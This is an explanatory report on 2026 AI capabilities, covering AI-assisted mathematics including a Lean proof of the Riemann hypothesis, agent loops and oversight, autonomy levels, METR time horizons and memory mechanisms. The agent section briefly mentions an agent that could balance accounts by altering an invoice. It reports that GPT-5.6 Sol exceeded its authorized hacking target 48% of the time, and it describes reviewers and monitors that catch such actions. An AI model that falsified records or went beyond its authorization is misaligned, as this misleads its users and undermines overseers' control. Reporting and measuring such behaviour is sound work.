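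*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing reward, using families of programming problems on which a model had no success in 128 attempts. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, so the model had something to learn from, and only later required a complete solution. After a long period with almost no full successes, the model's accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way this could happen. Through reinforcement learning, a model that already knew some made-up operations on strings of letters learned to apply two in a row. It could then handle longer chains that were not in its training.

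Reinforcement learning can therefore add abilities, at least in small models on narrow tasks, but it doesn't always do so, and it can reduce the range of problems a model solves when given many attempts. These studies provide little evidence about the limits of Astra or Claude in 2026, which had far more training. The distinction between adding an ability and making an existing one more reliable can also matter less in practice than in theory. A 5% chance of success per attempt is of little use to someone who can't tell which of 100 answers is right, but with a proof checker to identify right answers, success within 100 attempts is almost certain.

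### Are the results new?

Developers used to base their claims about reasoning mostly on contest results. In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that these problems are puzzles with known answers. A model cannot have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved, although its training data could still contain every idea the proof uses.

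Mathematicians used early AI successes to move about 100 of the open problems left by Paul Erdős into the "solved" column, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. AI mostly helped by finding solutions already in the literature. In many other cases, models combined existing theorems, and in at least two a model produced an original proof with little human input.

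*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. Some of these results came from AI alone and others from people with heavy AI assistance. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a machine might find by sifting through candidates, made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Many specialists had thought about these problems, so they are unlikely to have overlooked 32 easy ones.

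#### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. For suitable values of $s$, this is the infinite sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to other complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that wherever the extended function equals zero, apart from some well-understood cases, the real part of $s$ is exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis holds, the number of primes below $x$ differs from the standard estimate by roughly $\sqrt{x}$ at most.

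On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each deduction. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, verified the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

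This settles whether the proof is correct, but it is harder to say how original its ideas are or who came up with them. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's own account. He says that he directed the search, which began in a simpler setting and moved to one where he might combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses the months of expert guidance. He doubts that current AI could have produced the proof alone, and argues that an AGI would not have needed Alpöge to steer it.

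Marcus's point about guidance fairly describes this proof, but it doesn't apply to all the recent results. Chandra and colleagues mention cases in which people without formal mathematical training prompted the agents. His complaint that the proof, at some 250,000 pages, was hardly elegant became much weaker three days later, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems.

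Mathematicians are still working out what the proof does. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to it in conventional mathematical language, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide breaks the argument into thirteen hypotheses but does not yet prove them in that language, and it relies on the Lean version for some inputs. Until someone completes such a guide, it will be difficult to judge how much of the proof is a new idea rather than an enormous arrangement of old ones.

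#### Hundreds of results at once

By 6 October 2026, OpenAI had released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model completely solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%, and that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech et al. very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

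OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and it made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is a very high rate for open research problems. But the model had no result to publish for more than 90% of the problems, and someone who read only the 722 papers would not know this.

One paper proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge's proof superseded six weeks later. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers left after a series of exclusions. Leech and colleagues quote one assessment of its originality as "nothing much", and also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it an intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also getting the full hypothesis. Both could be right,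 because combining familiar methods may require no new concept and still be something no specialist had managed.

Another paper is about whether a single algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not need such a definition.

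In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that he recognised his own work in two of the solutions. The model had applied his favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics, to two problems that he says could not be farther apart. It also used two papers that applied or extended the technique. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". He had used the technique in unexpected places himself, which colleagues would normally count as originality in a mathematician. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, but he wrote this within days of their release, when nobody could have read them all closely.

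The GPT-6 Astra announcement includes a smaller example that is easier to measure. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann lowered the figure to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186.

#### Research calculations in physics

Chandra and colleagues tested more ordinary research. Their problems were unpublished, and a world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. Many were variations on published work. For example, one paper was about a black hole with gravity in five dimensions, and the problem was to calculate a related quantity in four. An agent had to find or recall the method, adapt the equations and carefully solve them numerically. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to solve the problem.

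| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Tokens written per problem, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 | About 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | About 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | About 115,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | About 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | About 194,000 |

Astra cost less than $3 per problem. DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as much as Astra but solved little more than half as many problems, so longer reasoning does not make up for lower quality. Each agent had only one run, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance.

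The black-hole problem also shows the difference between copying formulas and adapting them. With web search available, Gemini and GLM applied the published five-dimensional formulas, which are wrong in four dimensions, while Astra changed them correctly. The agents did almost as well without the web on problems that depend on detailed formulas, which suggests to Chandra and colleagues that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. The strongest models seem able to recall a very wide range of material and adapt it.

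Nobody had published the answers before, but Chandra and colleagues call the tasks "turn-the-crank" problems that need no great originality. They had excluded important open questions from the start, so their test could not have revealed a breakthrough even if a model was capable of one. When they wrote in October 2026, autonomous agents had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

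### Choosing the problem

Chandra and colleagues partly attribute the lack of breakthroughs to the order in which physicists work. A physicist needs a theory, then a good question about it, and then a way to turn that question into a definite calculation. The researchers' test began only after people had done all three steps.

In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor at some of the earlier work. When asked to propose new problems, they dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher may find a simpler one that is equally interesting, but agents are not good at changing direction like this. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences. But the Riemann proof fits the pattern, since it was Alpöge who started from a simpler setting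 and decided where to take the search next.

Unsolved problems are easy to think up. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, gives the example of working out the $10^{10^{10}}$-th digit of pi. He argues that most such problems aren't worth anyone's attention because they lead to no further insights or are too easy or too hard to learn from. He worries that AI is using up the good problems faster than mathematicians can replace them.

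Models may have some sense of which problems matter. Leech and colleagues cite an AI-ranked list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's release included apparent proofs for 90 of them. However, ranking questions that mathematicians already discuss is easier than thinking of a new one, a distinction Hassabis also draws. It is also hard to see how the training described above would teach a model to pose good questions, because the reward would come so late. Lean can check a proof in hours, but nobody in 1859 could have scored Riemann's conjecture against an answer key, and it took others generations of work to show how much depended on it.

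## How a model acts on its own

A reasoning model can work out how to sort through a firm's accounts, but it can't open them. An agent can open them because the harness runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. The model still only produces tokens, but each result can change what it produces next.

### The agent loop

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to reconcile October's 40 supplier invoices with its bank payments and list anything that doesn't match. The harness puts the request into the context window, along with descriptions of the tools for searching the invoices, reading the bank statement, editing a spreadsheet, and sending email.

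The model reads the request and writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The call might be a search for all invoices dated October. The harness checks that the agent has permission to use the tool, runs the search and adds the result to the context window. The model then runs again on the longer text. It might fetch the bank statement next, match 36 of the invoices to payments of the same amount to the same supplier, and record the matches in the spreadsheet.

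The other four invoices take more work. One is for $1,240, but the only payment to that supplier was for $1,204, so the agent opens the invoice to check whether someone swapped two digits. Two more, for $300 and $450, have no matching payments, but the firm paid the same supplier $750 on the 28th, which probably covers both. The agent finds no payment at all for the fourth, so it searches November's payments in case the firm paid late. The firm did not ask for any of these steps, and nobody could have listed them in advance without doing much of the work first.

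The run ends when the model writes a final report instead of another tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time, tokens or money. Stopping at the right moment is hard. An agent can present the 36 easy matches as a finished job, or keep searching for a payment the firm never made. If it is told to make the accounts balance, it could also do so by changing the invoice.

OpenAI tested for a problem similar to the last one by giving models hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete within the rules. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

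The same loop works when an agent operates ordinary software through the screen. The harness supplies a screenshot, and the model replies with a place to click or text to type. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task.

### Where people can step in

The firm can require a person's approval before certain tool calls. For example, it might let the agent read the bank statement freely but have a bookkeeper approve every email to a supplier. Requiring approval for every call would be safer in theory, but it would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and someone who has approved fifty harmless requests may not read the next one closely.

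The bookkeeper can also correct the agent partway through, for example by telling it to leave out one supplier because of a dispute. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated such a message as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that Astra is better at fitting the correction into the task. If the correction fails, she can stop the run and finish the spreadsheet herself.

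Sometimes an agent stops to ask the user a question. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models had to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything and delivered a finished site. The newer one, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. The longer an agent can work alone, the more effort it can waste on a wrong assumption, so an early question is often worth the interruption.

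In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can ask a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes a reasonable assumption about minor matters but waits for an answer on important ones. In the invoice task, it might assume that "October" refers to the date on the invoice, but wait before telling a supplier that its bill is wrong.

Software can do some of the checking too. Codex has an automatic reviewer that can refuse an agent's proposed action. OpenAI tried it on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. With the reviewer on, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% to 4.3%. Astra's fell less, from 2.4% to 1.8%, because there was less to catch. OpenAI also runs monitors that examine a model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. The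 company admits that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

### Autonomy as a permission

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy in "Levels of AGI" by how a person and an AI system divide the work.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and hands over small parts | Checking grammar |
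| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Summarising a set of documents |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training at chess against a program that also analyses the games |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Advancing scientific discovery with an AI system |
| 5: Agent | The AI works by itself | A fully autonomous personal assistant, which did not exist in 2023 |

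"Agent" has a narrower meaning in this table than usual. The invoice agent is an agent in the usual sense however closely the bookkeeper supervises it, but its level on this scale depends on how much she is involved. It would be at about level 2 if she approved each step, level 4 if it ran the job and left the disputed bills to her, and level 5 if nobody was involved until the report arrived.

Morris and colleagues write that more capable systems "unlock" higher levels of autonomy, but that a lower level may still be better for a given task. A level-5 system does not have to set its own goals. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* that current agents still depend on goals that people give them, as when a firm decides that its invoices need reconciling and the agent only works out how.

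Utah's rules for AI prescribing increase the system's autonomy in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot, begun on 5 October 2026, that lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards. From then on, they check only a weekly sample.

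A system can become more autonomous without becoming more capable. For example, medical software may need a doctor's approval before patient 100 gets any medicine but not before patient 101 does, even if the software hasn't changed.

The first 100 cases give the doctors some evidence about how well the system works, but not much. If it made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 patients without one, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. By the same reasoning, after 500 patients without a serious mistake, the doctors could rule out only rates above about 0.6%. That risk is probably tolerable for acne, especially since the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin. It would be much less tolerable for drugs that can kill at the wrong dose.

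In an earlier Utah pilot, permission for an AI system to work without review is set separately for each category of medicine. The system, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from issuing new ones or changing a patient's treatment. IT Brief UK reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. After an initial period of oversight for a category, clinicians stop reviewing the system's renewals there, though it can still refer a case to a person, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). The system could therefore work alone in one category while clinicians still check all its renewals in another.

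### Why long tasks are hard

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is $p^n$. With 99% success per step, an agent completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. With 99.9%, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. To have the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, an agent has to make roughly a tenth as many mistakes per step.

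Most mistakes don't ruin a task if the agent notices them in time. If it finds and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, the chance of finishing with none left becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

For 100 steps at 99% each, this gives:

| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent that fixes nine in ten of its mistakes ends up with as few errors as one that makes a tenth as many and fixes none. To fix a mistake, the agent needs some sign that it has made one. If it mistypes an amount in a spreadsheet, the total will no longer match the bank statement, and it can go back and look for the error. Programming constantly produces such signs, such as error messages and failed tests, which probably helps explain why agents became good at it so early.

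An agent can't always fix its own mistakes. It can correct a wrong figure in its spreadsheet, but it can't unsend an email that accuses a supplier of overcharging. It may also check its work using the same wrong assumption that caused the mistake. If it assumes that invoices exclude tax when they include it, it could get all 40 wrong in the same way and find no inconsistencies between them.

That example also breaks the assumption that steps fail independently. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in a hundred so badly that it gets every step wrong, and does every other task perfectly. It still gets 99% of its steps right on average, but it completes 99% of its tasks, not 37%. Researchers therefore have to test an agent on whole tasks, because they can't work out how it will do on a long task just from how often it gets a step right.

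### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this mainly with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it. It hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

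$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, $P(t)$ is the agent's predicted chance of success, and $k$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 80%.

Huxiu's summary gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%, but doesn't attribute the figures to METR or anyone else. METR's list of measurements runs only to May 2026, before Astra came out. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) also gives about 12 hours as METR's estimate for an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Huxiu may have confused the two models, so its figures are more useful for illustrating the curve than for rating Astra.

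The two horizons determine the whole curve, with $k = \ln 4 / \ln(720/70) \approx 0.59$. The last column below is for a hypothetical agent with the same 12-hour horizon but a constant chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work.

| Human time for the task | Success on the logistic curve | Success with a constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 70 minutes | 80% | 93% |
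| 3 hours | 70% | 84% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |

The logistic curve is much flatter than the curve for an agent with a constant risk of failure, which would still succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly four hours rather than 70 minutes. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how well they suit the agent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again can help with the mixed tasks, but not with the ones it always fails.

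Many people who depend on an agent would want it to succeed more than 80% of the time. Taken literally, the curve puts the 99% horizon at 19 seconds. That number is unreliable because it lies far outside the range where the curve has much data. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. Doing many short tasks in a row does not raise an agent's horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because different people could do them in parallel.

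#### How far to trust the numbers

The horizons METR measures have grown very quickly, doubling every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Less than two months later, she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

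She also warned against taking the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. METR (2026) also reports that correcting a mistake in its statistics lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

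In an outside check of the method, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual models' time horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better established than any one model's time horizon, but ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the trend.

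AI time horizons can double at a steady rate even when progress is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

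The larger doubt concerns the tasks themselves, which are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Agents' success also dropped substantially when researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer, not by someone who has maintained the same software for years.

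*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on judgement, which is harder to train by reinforcement learning because no program can check the result.

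### Freelance projects and research tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Half of the projects had taken the original freelancer more than 11 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if they judge that a reasonable client would find its work at least as good.

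In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, which would be 99 projects. It reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, chance could easily move a score by six points in either direction, but a gap of 20 points is too large to be due to chance.

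This is rapid progress for 13 months, but the best agent's work still fell short of the professional's on well over half of the projects, and Astra's fell short on nearly four in five. The index also excludes work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, so the remaining projects may suit agents better than freelance work in general. But real clients often send unsatisfactory work back with comments, and an agent that fails on its first delivery might succeed on its second.

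*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) examines the work that OpenAI's researchers give to agents. It estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The researchers did not limit their use to save money, since the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

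The study's great advantage is that it used real tasks, but researchers chose which ones to give the agents. If they withheld tasks they expected an agent to get wrong, 46% is too high for research as a whole. They may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the rise from 23% understates the improvement.

If agents succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, their 50% horizon on this work is probably two or three hours. METR's estimate for the much older Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds that those based on METR's are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as a similar one from Google. He had to estimate the METR-based horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, so some of the gap may come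 from the extrapolation.

Much of the remaining difference could come from whose working times are used to measure the tasks. An OpenAI researcher who knows the company's code may need two hours for a change that would take a newly hired contractor two days. The same change would then be a two-hour task by OpenAI's measure and a much longer one by METR's. Real tasks are also messier, as METR's own experiments would suggest. Naam is right that METR's horizons are not the length of office work an agent can take over, though METR makes the same point about its own figures.

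### A shop and a café

Running a business is messier still, because it has no brief and no end point. In April 2026 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models on practical work, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, in charge. According to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and gave the agent a budget of $100,000. Luna chose the stock and hired the staff.

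The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that the shop had lost $13,000 by late April. Huxiu puts the loss after four months at $62,000 and blames poor judgement, including late rent and routinely granting time off without question. Its summary doesn't attribute the $62,000 figure to Andon Labs. That loss is plausible, since four months' rent alone would come to $30,000, but the April figure has better support. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a local reporter's account of a September visit, also describes the shop as losing money fast.

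A loss in the first months is a weak test of an agent, because many new shops run by people also lose money, and Andon Labs didn't open a second shop with a human manager for comparison. How Luna managed its staff is more informative. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings but took months to go further. It had written a staff handbook with rules for such cases, but Andon Labs said the handbook had "disappeared from Luna's memory", as quoted in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026).

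Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after people at Andon Labs reminded it of the handbook, and people then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna was therefore much less autonomous than headlines about an AI boss firing a worker suggest. It then recommended a replacement who had already missed a scheduled interview.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, credits it with arranging electricity and internet, advertising for staff and getting a permit for outdoor seating. Each of these tasks has a clear end point. The agent did worse at daily ordering. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. By May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more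 than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. In November it was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, and Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that on many days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

Mona also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the agent's limited context window was the cause. She said that once the record of an order drops out of the window, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

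## How systems keep information between tasks

Petersson's explanation for the 6,000 napkins concerns the context window, the shortest-lived of several things developers call memory. Text in a context window lasts for one conversation or task, while a change to a model's weights can last as long as the model does. Summaries, files, searchable archives and automatically rewritten profiles fall in between. Persistent memory is information from earlier use that a system keeps and can use in later sessions.

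The differences are easiest to see by following one fact. On Thursday 1 October 2026, a user tells an assistant that her grant report is due on Tuesday. On Monday 5 October, she adds in the same conversation, "They've moved it to Friday." She doesn't mention the report again until Monday 9 November, when she opens a new conversation and asks when it is due. A good answer would be that it was due on Friday 9 October, a month ago, and that the assistant has no record of whether she sent it.

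| Mechanism | Contents | Who or what selects them | How they return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The current conversation | Nobody, until it is full | The model processes them for every token it writes |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | Private reasoning, or a summary of older history | The developer's software and the model | Software puts them back in the window |
| Notes in files | Short written entries | The user or the model | The harness loads them, or the model opens the file |
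| Retrieval | Past exchanges in full | A search program, when a question arrives | The best matches enter the window |
| Background consolidation | A profile of the user | A model, between conversations | The profile enters the window of a new conversation |
| Changed weights | Numbers inside the model | Whoever assembles the training data | They affect every token, with no separate step |

Every way of keeping information between tasks, except changing the model's weights, works by putting tokens back into the context window, so it is subject to the window's costs and limits.

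### The context window

On 5 October the window contains both messages, and a current model can easily infer that Friday replaces Tuesday. In the new conversation on 9 November, the window contains neither message. If the user reopens the old conversation, both messages are still there, but the model can't determine that five weeks have passed unless the software supplies the current date.

Long windows take up a lot of computer memory. For each token, the network saves intermediate results called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them every time it writes another token. With $L$ layers, $h$ sets of keys and values per layer, $d$ numbers in each and $b$ bytes per number, a window of $n$ tokens takes up

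$$\text{bytes} = 2 \, L \, h \, d \, b \, n$$

For each token in its context, Llama 3.1 70B stores 8 keys and 8 values in each of its 80 layers. Each key or value has 128 numbers, usually at 2 bytes per number, so the stored data takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. The computer has to read all of it again for each new token.

When the window is full, the software must refuse the request or drop some of the text. *Experiment Report*, from the shopping-app company Fetch Rewards, describes a long test conversation with its AI shopping assistant that failed on the seventh turn, at about 272,000 tokens. The model, GPT-5 mini, had a window of 400,000 tokens, but the window also has to leave room for the reply, which probably explains the difference. The later GPT-5.4 has a window of a million tokens, but an assistant that people use every day would eventually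 fill that too.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

After a reasoning model answers, the software can discard its private reasoning steps or keep them available. Keeping them is called retained reasoning. Suppose the assistant worked out that the user's finance office takes two days to sign forms, so forms due on Friday had to be sent by Wednesday. With retained reasoning, it can use that conclusion on the next turn without working it out again. OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, a reference page for programmers, describes software sending earlier reasoning back to the model along with the messages and tool calls. This reasoning fills the context window faster because it can be much longer than the answer.

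Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary to make room. A programmer using OpenAI's models sets a threshold, such as 200,000 tokens. When a conversation crosses it, OpenAI's server produces a compaction item that keeps the main facts and reasoning in fewer tokens, and the model continues from it. The item is encrypted, so neither the programmer nor the user can read it to check what it left out.

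Whether a fact survives compression depends on where it came from. A forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's instructions, under which the software kept every user message word for word and compressed the rest. Under that rule, both of the user's messages about her deadline would survive. But if the assistant had learned of the new date by opening an email from the funder, "Friday" would survive only if the summary included it.

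Compaction can also lose tools and reasoning, however good the summary is. If a programmer requests compaction explicitly, tools added earlier in the conversation don't carry over, although they do when compaction is automatic. OpenAI warns that with its 6.2 and later models, reusing a compaction made with custom instructions can cause later reasoning to disappear. Compaction doesn't help the user in November, because the compacted history belongs to the old conversation.

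### Notes in files

Notes are the simplest kind of persistent memory. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that every session of its coding tool, Claude Code, starts with a fresh context window, and that two kinds of file carry information between sessions. The user writes instructions in one kind, and the model writes notes in the other, based on the user's corrections and preferences.

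OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, which is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, extracts details such as preferences, routines and known pitfalls, removes passwords and other secrets, and saves the result in a folder on the user's computer. It skips very short conversations and can postpone the work when the user is close to a usage limit. An optional feature, described in OpenAI's *Chronicle*, also makes notes from pictures of the user's screen, so it could record the new deadline if the funder's email was open in another window.

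Text files take up little storage, and a person can read, correct or delete them. But they use tokens each time the model reads them, and they can contain simple mistakes. An assistant that wrote "Report due Tuesday" on 1 October might add "Report due Friday" on 5 October without removing the first line. Daniel Vaughan's *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (2026) includes a script for Codex users that looks for duplicate decisions where neither entry is marked as replacing the other. A correct entry can also mislead if it says only "Friday", because a model that reads it on 9 November could take it to mean 13 November.

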